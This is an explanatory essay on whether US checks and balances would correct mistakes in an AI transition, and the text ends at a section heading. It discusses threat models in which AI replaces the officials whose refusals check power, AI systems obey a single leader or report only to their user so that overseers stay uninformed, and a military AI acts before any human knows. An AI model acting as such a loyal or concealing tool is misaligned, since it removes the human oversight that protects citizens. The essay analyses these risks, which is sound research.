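# Whether American Checks and Balances Would Correct Mistakes in a US-Led AI Transition

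## The Question and the American System of Checks

American companies build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and many people in Washington and Silicon Valley want to keep it that way. Whoever develops a powerful technology first also makes the first big mistakes with it. A government might give AI systems a role in policing or war that it later regrets. A company might release a system that causes widespread damage, or a president might use one to bypass Congress. If the United States leads in AI and makes a mistake like these, will its own institutions correct it?

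A US-led AI transition is a period in which American firms or the American government are first to build AI able to remake economic and military power. Some people think American checks and balances would correct mistakes made during it. They point to the courts, the states, elections, the press and private watchdog groups, and to a long record of Americans using them to undo bad decisions. Others think these institutions have always depended on something outside the Constitution. A president needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and a government needs people to work and pay taxes, so leaders have to keep many people more or less willing to cooperate. Advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most of the work that officials, soldiers and employees do now, could end that need.

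The answer matters most to people choosing between racing and slowing down. In 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked every leading laboratory to slow down together. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, did not. The usual argument against slowing is that China would get ahead. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement with the words "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how lobbyists used the same argument against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to warn Californians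 that a bill requiring safety tests on powerful models would give China the lead.

People who want America to win the AI race usually also believe that American institutions will correct American mistakes afterwards. On that view, haste is acceptable because a bad decision made in a hurry can still be undone. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against this belief. It models a race to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side would prefer that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. The paper gives three reasons to hold back. A rival that feels cornered might start a war, the developers might lose control of the system, and those who do control it would gain power inside the United States that checks and balances could probably not contain. If American checks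 are strong, this last danger shrinks and the case for restraint weakens, though the risks of war and of an uncontrollable system would remain.

### Five channels of correction

The American Constitution is based on the separation of powers. Congress makes laws and controls spending, the president carries out the laws and commands the armed forces, and the courts decide cases. Each branch has formal checks on the others, which are legal powers to stop or undo what another body does. For example, the president can veto a bill, and two-thirds of both houses of Congress can override the veto. Institutional pluralism is the broader division of power among bodies that do not all answer to one another, including state governments, newspapers and private associations as well as the federal branches.

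Federalism, the division of power between the national government and the fifty states, lets a state legislate on most matters of health and safety without federal permission. A state can also sue the federal government and prosecute people under its own criminal law, and a presidential pardon does not cover state crimes. It can decline to help the federal government, because the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress cannot order state officers to run a federal programme. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, limits these powers. A valid federal statute overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can bar the states from regulating an entire subject if it has power over that subject. An executive order displaces state law only where a statute or the Constitution gives the president authority over the matter. A state can therefore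 write its own rules for AI companies, but Congress can override them.

Courts have the strongest formal check, judicial review, which is the power to set aside a law or an official act that violates the Constitution. The Supreme Court claimed this power in *Marbury v. Madison* in 1803. Federal judges serve for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them, and Congress cannot cut their pay, so they can rule against a president without risking their jobs or salaries. But courts can review a mistake only if someone sues and shows a concrete injury, a requirement that lawyers call standing. The government can also withhold evidence by claiming that it would reveal state secrets. Courts rely on officials to obey rulings against the executive, because the marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, and so ultimately for the president.

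A free press can publish almost anything it finds out, but it has limited power to obtain information. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. But reporters cannot compel anyone to talk, and in 1972 the Court ruled that the First Amendment gives them no right to withhold the names of their sources from a grand jury. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but agencies may hold back classified material and trade secrets. The Act also does not cover private companies' own files, a large gap for AI because private companies hold most of what a reporter would want to see. Even when the press exposes a mistake, it cannot reverse it and can only put pressure on others to act.

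Elections can remove some of the people responsible for a mistake. Voters choose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate every two years, and a president every four. A new Congress can repeal a law, cut off money, summon witnesses or impeach, although convicting a president takes two-thirds of the Senate. Voters cannot recall a federal official between elections or settle a single question by national referendum. A voter who dislikes a surveillance programme but likes the state of the economy has to weigh both in one vote for president.

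Civil society consists of the associations through which people act together outside government, such as unions, churches, universities, professional bodies and advocacy groups. The First Amendment protects their right to speak, assemble and petition. They supply much of what the other channels need, including plaintiffs, lawyers, expert witnesses and campaign volunteers. They cannot issue binding orders. Their strongest means of pressure is refusing to cooperate, and the law limits even that. Federal employees, for example, may not strike.

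Soldiers, officials and employees can also withhold their cooperation by refusing orders individually, without acting through any organisation. Citizens have economic leverage because the state and firms need their labour, taxes and spending. The Constitution creates neither of these checks. *Liberty by Design* calls such restraints "implicit guardrails". An institution often avoids an illegal act because its employees might refuse to carry it out. Optimists and sceptics disagree mainly over how well the five channels would work without these guardrails.

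### What counts as self-correction

A self-correcting system can detect, contest and reverse its own mistakes, and make them harder to repeat, before the harm is permanent. These are separate steps, and a system can fail at any one of them. A mistake is detected when someone outside the original decision learns what happened and has enough evidence to say so. It is contested when someone with legal standing, votes or public attention forces those responsible to answer for it. It is reversed when the practice stops, and reversed more fully if the people harmed receive some redress. It becomes harder to repeat when the law or the institution changes so that the next official who tries the same thing meets an obstacle.

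The National Security Agency's collection of telephone records is a useful example because the programme was secret, technical and popular with the people running it. In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the agency to collect bulk records of who called whom, when and for how long, though not what they said. *USA Today* reported the outline of the programme in 2006, but the government did not confirm it. Lawsuits against telephone companies for helping with surveillance failed after Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity in 2008. The programme then continued after the presidency passed to the other party.

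Proof of the programme became public only in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published a secret court order copied by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency. The order directed a Verizon company to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union, a legal advocacy group, was one of those customers, which gave it standing to sue, and it did so within days. It lost in the trial court but won on appeal in May 2015, when the judges held that the statute the government relied on had never authorised the programme. In June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the agency's bulk collection that November. The Act also made a repeat harder by requiring the government to name a specific person, account or similar target when it asked for records, and by letting outside lawyers argue against it before the secret surveillance court. In 2018, however, the agency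 announced that it was deleting records from the replacement system, some of which it had no authority to receive.

The system passed each step, but slowly and with considerable luck. The correction lag, the time between a mistake and its effective reversal, was about fourteen years from the start of the programme and about two and a half from Snowden's disclosure. Congress, the courts and the press each did something the others could not have done, while the states contributed very little. If the wait was tolerable, it was because the mistake stayed reversible throughout. When Congress told the agency to stop, it stopped. The worry about AI is lock-in, a situation that ordinary politics can no longer undo. A correction lag of fourteen years would be too long if a mistake produced lock-in after two.

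### Three versions of the claim

"America corrects its mistakes" can mean several things, and people slide between them.

The absolute version of the claim is that the system does find and repair its errors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes close to this in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, where he writes that American laws, courts and norms have "withstood the test of hundreds of years". This version is the most reassuring but also the easiest to challenge, since one grave error that nobody repaired in time counts against it. Most of its defenders would probably settle for "usually", and then the important question is which errors the system would fail to correct.

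The comparative version of the claim is that the United States corrects its mistakes better than China does. This is easier to defend, because the American record can be mediocre as long as China's is worse. It is also the version that matters in a race, where the practical alternative to an American lead may be a Chinese one. Katzke and Futerman accept that American dominance would be better than Chinese or Russian dominance if the United States stayed liberal and democratic, but they object to assuming that it would. Comparing the two countries as they are now does not show what the winner would be like after it had built superintelligence.

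Under the conditional version, the United States corrects its mistakes only while AI stays below some level of ability. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a slow version of this argument: as AI takes over administration, security and justice, protests and public consultations may lose their effect, because the state depends less on human cooperation and gets better at predicting resistance. The concern is not limited to critics of a race. "Traditional checks and balances weren't designed for this," says *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a paper on how a national programme to build superintelligence should work.

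The conditional version is hard to test because every past success of American institutions happened below the threshold. The telephone case fits it as well as it fits the optimists' view. The events after June 2013 depended on one man with access to the files deciding to break his employer's rules. If an AI system had done his job and followed its instructions, the agency might have kept its secret for much longer. A person can also hold both the comparative and conditional versions, believing that American institutions are better than China's today and that neither country's would survive advanced AI.

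### Where AI stood in late 2026

How much the conditional version matters now depends on how close AI is to the threshold. The best-known yardstick comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines METR's 50% time horizon as the time humans need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. On METR's original chart, that time doubled about every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). METR's update of November 2026 added longer and more open-ended tasks, and found continued exponential gains on some abilities but weaker results on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The trend looks more reliable than the individual values.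 *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more uncertainty about the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Figures on AI companies' own work are self-reported. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. But Anthropic's benchmark scores rose only about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, so results have probably sped up much less than staff feel they have.

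Informed people draw very different conclusions from these numbers. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) treats that date as an outlier and reports that even the worried community mostly expects such extreme risks in a few years. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with checkable answers, and that AI completes far less research work inside OpenAI and Google than the popular forecasts imply, with the gap widening. OpenAI's figures give him some support. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that runs and serves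 its models. Such systems are some way from replacing an army or a civil service, though their success rates were much lower in March.

Outsiders have trouble settling the disagreement, because the companies hold the best evidence. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI caused most of the recent acceleration there. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster, which may well be true. State laws, agreements with the White House and bills in Congress are slowly producing requirements for independent audits. For now, Mother Jones reported, access for a group like METR depends on each company's policy.

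## The Case That American Institutions Correct Their Mistakes

People who expect American institutions to correct mistakes about AI usually assume that presidents, legislators and company executives will blunder, and that some will try to take more power than they should have. They trust the system because its designers assumed the same.

### Madison's design

*The Federalist 51* appeared in a New York newspaper in February 1788, while Americans were still debating whether to ratify the Constitution. James Madison probably wrote it, though Alexander Hamilton also claimed it. Madison argues that written limits alone have not been enough to keep each branch of government within its limits, so the officials of each branch need the legal means to resist the others and a personal reason to do so. A senator who enjoys being powerful, for example, will defend the powers of the Senate. "Ambition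 must be made to counteract ambition," Madison writes, and the scheme works even if every official is selfish.

Madison also points out that Americans divide power between the federal and state governments and again within each, which he calls a "double security". He thought a large country would contain so many interests and sects that a majority could rarely unite for an unjust purpose. He expected the main danger to come from Congress, so he wanted to split it into two houses. People who worry about AI mostly fear the presidency, but rivalry between officials is supposed to check whichever branch overreaches.

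Eight days earlier, in *The Federalist 46*, Madison had described how the states could resist an overreaching federal government. Governors could show their disapproval, legislatures could obstruct, and the people could refuse to cooperate with federal officers. If several neighbouring states did this together, he thought, the federal government would hardly want to face them. He also considered the extreme case of a federal army sent to crush the states. He estimated that the country could support at most 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers, and that nearly half a million armed citizens would oppose them under officers of their own choosing.

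That military arithmetic is long out of date, but the essay ends with an argument that does not need it. If the federal government depends on the people, it will not dare to scheme against them, and if it does not, it will lack their confidence and the states will easily defeat it with popular support. Both halves assume that popular support decides the contest. *The Federalist 51* likewise calls dependence on the people the "primary controul" on government and the separation of powers one of the "auxiliary precautions", which optimists about AI usually emphasize when they cite Madison.

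### Removing bad rulers

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the modern version of the argument in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which he wrote in exile during the Second World War. He thought political philosophers should have asked how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage, but for centuries they had asked who should rule. He called a government a democracy if people can remove it without bloodshed, for example at an election, and a tyranny if they can remove it only by revolution.

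This helps the optimists, because voters only need to notice when an AI policy has gone badly and be able to dismiss the people responsible, without knowing in advance which policy is right. But Popper attached the condition that reform be gradual, because a government that changes one thing at a time can compare the result with what it expected and adjust. If it remakes a whole society at once, it cannot tell which change caused which effect, and a fast AI transition would be more like that.

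The historian Yuval Noah Harari extends the idea from governments to institutions in general. In a passage from *Nexus* (2024) quoted in *A Way with Words, Part 3* (2024), he describes a dictatorship as a centralised information network without strong self-correcting mechanisms, and a democracy as a distributed network that has them. In a filmed talk, *Why advanced societies fall for mass delusion*, he compares self-correction to a child learning to walk by falling over and trying something else. He says elections let a country do the same, whereas nobody inside Russia can correct Vladimir Putin's mistakes. A review in Philosophy Now, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, adds that dictatorships also err because all information flows to the centre, which receives more than it can handle.

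Harari's own account makes that advantage look less secure once AI arrives. He says the Soviet Union could not watch everyone because it had too few secret police to follow people and too few analysts to read the reports, whereas AI systems do not sleep and could read everything. He also does not think existing laws will be enough. Since nobody can foresee the dangers, he wants new institutions with the best people and technology, able to respond as dangers appear. He defends self-correction as a principle, but he does not seem confident that America's present institutions will supply it.

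### Why several channels are better than one

Suppose a president orders an unlawful use of AI, and four channels could force him to stop: a federal court, Congress, a group of states, and a press campaign that makes the policy too unpopular to continue. Suppose also that each channel fails half the time. The order survives only if all four fail. If their failures are independent, the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%, so the four channels together would stop about 94% of such orders.

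This is the best argument for institutional pluralism, and it explains why optimists are not much troubled when a court or a Congress fails. But it depends on the failures being unrelated. Suppose that in one case in five something disables every channel at once, and that otherwise each channel fails 37.5% of the time, independently of the rest. Each channel still fails half the time overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5), so anyone who studied the courts or the press separately would see no difference. The chance that all four fail, however, rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375⁴, or about 22%.

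| Number of channels | Chance the mistake survives if failures are unrelated | Chance it survives if one case in five disables every channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
| 4 | 6% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 20% |

In the right-hand column, extra channels soon stop helping because no number of them can bring the risk below 20%. A reformer in that position would do better to address the common cause than to add a ninth check.

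Secrecy is one such cause. If only a leak can expose a programme, as with the phone records, the chance of correction can never be higher than the chance of a leak. Party loyalty is another. Madison wanted the members of each branch to draw their authority from the people through "channels, having no communication whatever with one another", although he accepted exceptions, notably for judges. He did not plan for national parties, which link the branches. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that members of Congress mostly behave as members of their party. On their account, Congress checks a president of the other party energetically and a president of its own party weakly, so the strength of Madison's mechanism depends on election results.

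### The steel seizure of 1952

In the spring of 1952, while the United States was fighting in Korea, the steel companies and the steelworkers' union could not agree on wages, and the union called a national strike for 9 April. On the evening of 8 April, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman announced the order on radio and television, and said that the army could not do without steel. No statute gave him this power. Congress had considered letting the government seize plants when it passed the Taft-Hartley Act on labour disputes in 1947, and had decided against it.

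Sawyer asked the presidents of the steel companies to keep running their mills for the government, and the workers stayed at their jobs. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and invited it to act if it disagreed. Congress neither approved the seizure nor ended it.

The companies' lawyers went to court within hours. When the case came before Judge David Pine, a government lawyer told him that the only limits on the president's executive power were the ballot box and impeachment. Pine ruled against the government on 29 April. An appeals court suspended his order the next day, and the Supreme Court took the case on 3 May without waiting for the appeals court to decide it. The justices heard argument on 12 May and ruled six to three on 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that the seizure was unlawful. Truman or his predecessor, Franklin Roosevelt, had appointed all nine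 justices, and two of Truman's four appointees voted against him. Truman returned the mills at once. The workers then went on strike for more than seven weeks.

In Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills 55 days after he ordered it. The case also made a repeat harder, mainly through Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence, which courts still use. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. A president who tried to commandeer AI companies' data centres without a statute would have to overcome this precedent.

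The most encouraging detail for an optimist is that the courts corrected the mistake even though Congress did nothing useful, as the probability argument predicts when there are several channels for correction. But several features made this case easy. The president announced the seizure on television. The companies he harmed were rich, with standing to sue and excellent lawyers, and they had lost control of property that a court could return. The phone-records programme had none of these features and took fourteen years to correct. Jackson doubted that judges could correct such mistakes alone, and warned that only Congress could keep its own power from slipping away, whatever the Court decided.

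Truman also obeyed, though he thought the ruling was wrong and the Court had no forces of its own to enforce it against the commander in chief. Optimists regard such obedience as an established American habit, and for most of the country's history they have been right.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner has applied this confidence to superintelligence more directly than anyone else. In his chapter *The Project*, he predicts that the American government will take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through a joint venture with the leading laboratories and cloud companies. He mainly forecasts this arrangement, but he also defends it.

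He starts from the claim that superintelligence will be a weapon first. In *Situational Awareness* he compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, when it won the ground war in a hundred hours. He expects the present American arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s. If he is right, superintelligence needs a chain of command, as every other weapon of that kind has, to settle who may order its use and who answers for it.

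Democratic societies have long put their militaries under elected governments, so Aschenbrenner considers it radical to leave a weapon like advanced AI under the command of the head of a private company. The United States does not rely on companies with rival arsenals to keep nuclear weapons in check. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that it had been "an enormous civilizational achievement" for governments to acquire the biggest guns, because people could then settle disputes in court instead of fighting the next town.

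Aschenbrenner then compares the track records of American institutions and AI companies. American courts, laws and norms have restrained a government that could already kill nearly every civilian in the country or seize power if it chose to. The special governance structures that AI companies have tried, he says, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He means OpenAI, whose nonprofit board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) recounts that about 700 employees threatened to resign, and that within five days the board had reinstated Altman and changed its own membership. Aschenbrenner calls his reasoning Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted institutions that had lasted over newly invented ones.

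His reasons go beyond the balance of power. He writes that he believes in freedom and democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and that people should therefore put their faith in "mechanisms of error correction, experimentation, competition, and adaption". This is close to Popper's view. It also makes the stakes higher for him than for most supporters of a race, because if America won and then lost its ability to correct itself, his reason for wanting it to win would be gone.

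He proposes several checks for the Project. Congress would have to approve trillions of dollars in spending, which would give it some control. Neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project, so he suggests requiring the Senate to confirm the Project's key officials. He also wants a coalition modelled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO allies would contribute talent, chips and industry, and would have a say in how the Project used its power. When Patel pressed him, he added the courts and the First Amendment.

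Aschenbrenner says that "scarcely any attention" has gone into how the checks and balances will work or what a sane chain of command looks like. He is not confident that the government would run the Project competently. When Patel asked what people outside the Project would have left to trade with those inside it, Aschenbrenner said that he did not know and that it would "be rough".

Patel's main objection was that the institutions have nearly broken several times and that most countries in history have suffered dictatorship, revolution or ruinous war. The institutions' survival so far does not prove that the risk was low, just as eighty years without a nuclear war do not prove that nuclear weapons are safe. Aschenbrenner replied that the institutions did hold. Both statements are true, but a single country's history cannot show whether its institutions were robust or lucky.

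Patel and Aschenbrenner also disagreed about whether private gun ownership protects against a takeover. Patel thought that millions of privately owned rifles make one harder, much as Madison thought the militia would, and pointed to Vietnam and Afghanistan. Aschenbrenner answered that the government could crush armed resistance, but that legal and constitutional restraints prevent it from doing so. If he is right, his case rests entirely on those restraints.

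Some critics reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. A reply to Aschenbrenner in *On Dwarksh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that bombs only destroy, so a president cannot use them to reshape a country to his liking. A superintelligence that obeyed him could carry out his wishes in detail, so the temptation to use it would be much greater. The same reply objects that a government is a collection of individuals with incentives of their own, some of them monstrous. Madison's design starts from the same premise, and it depends on those individuals being numerous and wanting different things.

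### What defenders concede in 2025 and 2026

By May 2026, according to Dubach, the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions and no coalition of democracies had formed, though some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines are still to come. Dubach thinks the institutions Aschenbrenner admired did hold, at least in a narrow sense. Power changed hands peacefully after the 2024 election, and the Federal Reserve kept its independence on interest rates despite political pressure. But they held "in a direction he did not predict", because the government they restrained preferred commercial deals to a national project. Dubach also argues that Burke's ideas count against the Project, since Burke distrusted sudden, sweeping change and the Project would be a crash programme to absorb an industry within a few years. He suggests that a real follower of Burke would strengthen the companies' own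 governance, bring the state in slowly and keep several firms working in parallel.

Among people who run AI companies, Dario Amodei is the most prominent defender of democracies' lead in AI. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (26 January 2026) argues that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves against autocracies. He worries most about China, which he describes as an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance state, second only to the United States in AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as writing that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me."

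Amodei's confidence in democracies has limits. He wants them to use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He would ban, without exception, mass surveillance of a country's own people and propaganda aimed at them. He finds autonomous weapons harder to judge because they have legitimate defensive uses, and he mainly fears that there will be too few "fingers on the button". Such rules would be unnecessary if he thought ordinary checks would catch the abuse in time. Critics have noted that his company holds a $200 million Pentagon contract, and some accuse it of stoking fear to hold back competitors. Those interests may influence his recommendations, but admitting that his own side's institutions might fail does not obviously serve them.

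Amodei also has doubts about timing. Fortune (2026) reports his concern that political systems may not be mature enough to handle the power that is coming. He writes on his website that Congress can take several years to pass a law, and that in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. His forecasts have not all come true. Early in 2025 he predicted that AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. Fortune found this largely true at Anthropic, but put the figure at 20% to 40% in most other businesses. Slower progress would give Congress more time, though a law that takes years could still arrive late.

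*America's Superintelligence Project* calls for safeguards, modelled on the nuclear chain of command, to prevent any person or group from wielding superintelligence unchecked. That model is less reassuring than it sounds, because the president alone can order a nuclear launch and no other official has a legal veto. Rules that require two people to act together apply to the officers who handle the weapons, not to the president. The remaining safeguard against a reckless president is the chance that an officer will judge the launch order illegal and refuse to pass it on.

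### The general who refuses

Aschenbrenner relies on the same safeguard. In his list of things that have kept the American government in check, the only concrete example is "generals refusing to follow illegal orders". The law allows a general to refuse, but his refusal has effect only because the president needs him and his soldiers to obey.

According to a footnote in the same chapter, AI would remove that need. Aschenbrenner argues that the head of an AI company could plausibly overthrow the government, and that this "wouldn't even require cooperation from AI lab employees", because AI would have replaced most of them. He uses the point against private companies, but the same systems would also let a president do without many of his staff. In his chapter on China, he makes the same argument about dictators, whose robot soldiers and police would obey perfectly and so end the risk of coups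 and popular revolts. He does not explain why robots serving the American government would be less obedient.

His partial answer to Patel was that the AI systems should follow the Constitution, just as generals must refuse unlawful orders. That might work if engineers can make such instructions reliable and nobody can secretly change them. But a general decides for himself when the order arrives, while whoever trains an AI system decides beforehand what it will refuse. In the Project, the government would supervise the training.

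## The Case That the Checks Depend on People AI Could Replace

Many people besides generals can stop an unlawful order. Aides, lawyers, managers and clerks handle most orders before anyone carries them out, and any of them can obstruct one. Sceptics argue that American checks depend on these people, and on the citizens whose work and taxes keep the government going.

### How people stop an order

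Suppose a president wants the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to audit several thousand donors to the other party. He tells an aide, who can quietly do nothing or warn him that he is committing a crime. A 1998 law forbids a president or his staff to ask for the audit of a particular taxpayer. If the aide passes the order on, the head of the IRS can refuse it, resign or tell Congress. The agency's lawyers can write a memo explaining why the order is illegal, and a congressional committee can later demand the memo.

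Staff then have to match the donors' names with their tax files, and they would soon see what the list was. Auditors can work slowly, find that nobody owes anything and close the cases. Any of these people can call a reporter. If a donor sues, the Justice Department needs a lawyer willing to defend the audits before a judge, and the officials involved may have to testify under oath.

The 1998 law relies on the same people. It requires an IRS employee who receives such a request to report it to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside the government. If a president could give the order to software instead, no employee would receive a request to report.

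Something like this happened in September 1972, when President Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, gave the IRS commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of Democrats to investigate. Walters took it to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked the list in a safe and handed it to a congressional committee the next year.

An official's refusal can matter even when it does not stop an order. In October 1973 Nixon wanted to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next official in line dismissed Cox. But the public saw from the refusals that something was wrong. Nixon had to accept a new special prosecutor, and he resigned within ten months.

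### Five people or five hundred

An unlawful plan is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of exposing the plan, and each decides independently. The chance that 500 people all stay silent is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the chance of exposure is about 99.3%. With five people, the chance of exposure is about 4.9%. If AI systems matched the names, chose the cases, wrote the letters and drafted the legal papers, a president might need only five people.

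The independence assumption leaves out the possibility that fear, loyalty or a shared belief that the plan is justified could silence everyone at once. Suppose that half the time one of these cuts each person's chance of speaking up to 0.01%, and that the rest of the time the chance is 1.99%. The average is still 1%, but a large group is less likely to include anyone who speaks up.

| People who know | Chance of exposure if each decides independently | Chance of exposure if the whole group is silenced half the time |
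|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 52% |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | 70% |

American history has many examples of the right-hand column. In 1942 the army forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast into camps. The removal was public, and few of the soldiers and officials involved refused. Agency staff, judges on a secret court and some members of Congress knew for years about the collection of telephone records, and many of them thought it was lawful.

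So the human check that AI might remove is less reliable than the 99.3% figure suggests, though sceptics sometimes write as if it rarely failed. But with only five people, the chance of exposure is below 5% on either assumption. The real figure could be lower, because a president would choose five people he trusted. It could also be higher, because five people running the whole plan would understand it, while a clerk handling one file in a group of 500 might never realise anything was wrong.

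### Guardrails nobody wrote down

Jordan Fisher, a programmer, lists about thirty restraints of this kind in *Liberty by Design*, published in May 2025. Some are familiar, such as the freedom to quit or to blow the whistle. Others are less obvious. For example, he points out that would-be tyrants need loyal helpers above all, and that the most capable people often refuse to serve them, so tyrants end up with incompetent ones. AI could give a tyrant very capable helpers whose loyalty he did not have to win.

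Fisher also argues that an oversight board can vote that the person running a powerful AI system must stop, but it needs other people to notice if he ignores the vote and to cut off his access. Today any employee can go round the boss and tell the board. If AI systems report only to their user, the board may never find out. He makes a similar point about police officers, who let many small offences go. There are so many laws that almost everyone breaks one eventually, and a leader with automated enforcement could use those offences against his opponents.

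One of his examples does not quite fit. He credits the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov with refusing to launch nuclear weapons in 1983, but Petrov worked at an early-warning centre and had no order to launch. When the centre's computers showed incoming American missiles, Petrov correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He doubted a machine's warning, and nobody had asked him to do anything unlawful.

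Fisher's most important argument is that lawmakers wrote the formal rules for a government staffed by people. They could leave gaps because they expected officials' consciences, fears and slowness to fill them. The 1998 tax law is a good example. If he is right, a constitution that worked well for two centuries could work badly after automation, even if every official still followed its text.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies similar reasoning to rulers who care nothing for the law. Today even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers to keep ruling, and this spreads power through society. If AI could replace all of these people and obeyed one leader, he would no longer need them, or even the loyalty of the supporters who first backed him.

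The three researchers say that this argument depends on AI far more advanced than the systems of 2025, and on governments and armies using it in place of people. They do not expect AI systems to be blindly loyal to leaders by default, since many people will press for systems that follow the law, especially in the armed forces. But they fear that leaders will push hard for loyal systems and that competition with rival countries will rush the decision.

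### Rozenshtein's five mechanisms

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and a former lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division, thinks the trouble could start much sooner. His published lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the presidency. He thinks all five are possible with the tools of 2025 or the next few years, and says none requires superintelligence or even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks.

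Presidents gain legal powers in an emergency, and judges usually defer to them, although the Supreme Court did not in the 1952 steel seizure case. Rozenshtein argues that these powers have been limited mainly because emergencies end. Hostile governments with AI could attack power grids and banks so often that the emergency never ends, and the surveillance built for one attack would still be running when the next one came. More than 40 national emergencies were already in force when he spoke, so he is describing how AI could speed up an existing pattern.

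Rozenshtein calls the next mechanism perfect enforcement. Prosecutors and agencies ignore most violations because they lack the staff to pursue them all, and the Supreme Court has largely left those choices to them for that reason. An AI system might find every person who has overstayed a visa and start a case against each one. Congress set harsh penalties assuming that officials would overlook minor cases, so enforcing every law would punish people more than Congress intended. Rozenshtein admits that this could also be fairer, because the system would treat identical cases alike. But arrests and hearings would still need officers and judges, so enforcement would probably become selective again at that stage, and the president would have far more cases to choose from.

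Information dominance is the use of AI to flood the public with government messages. The First Amendment does not limit what the government says, and until now the cost of staff has limited how much it could say. Rozenshtein imagines a scandal in which each voter sees a message written for her, explaining why the congressional investigation threatens something she cares about. He assumes these messages would work, but the president's opponents would have similar tools, and people may learn to distrust the messages.

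On national security, Rozenshtein borrows the phrase "double black box" from Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia. The inner box is an AI system whose decisions even its makers cannot fully explain, and the outer one is official secrecy. A member of Congress would have to get through both. In his example, a military AI system detects a foreign attack on the electrical grid in the middle of the night and disables the attacker's networks within three minutes. Congress learns about it from television. But the president has no part in the decision either and hears about it at breakfast, so the example is about people in general losing control to machines and does little to show that power would flow to the president.

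### The president's oracle

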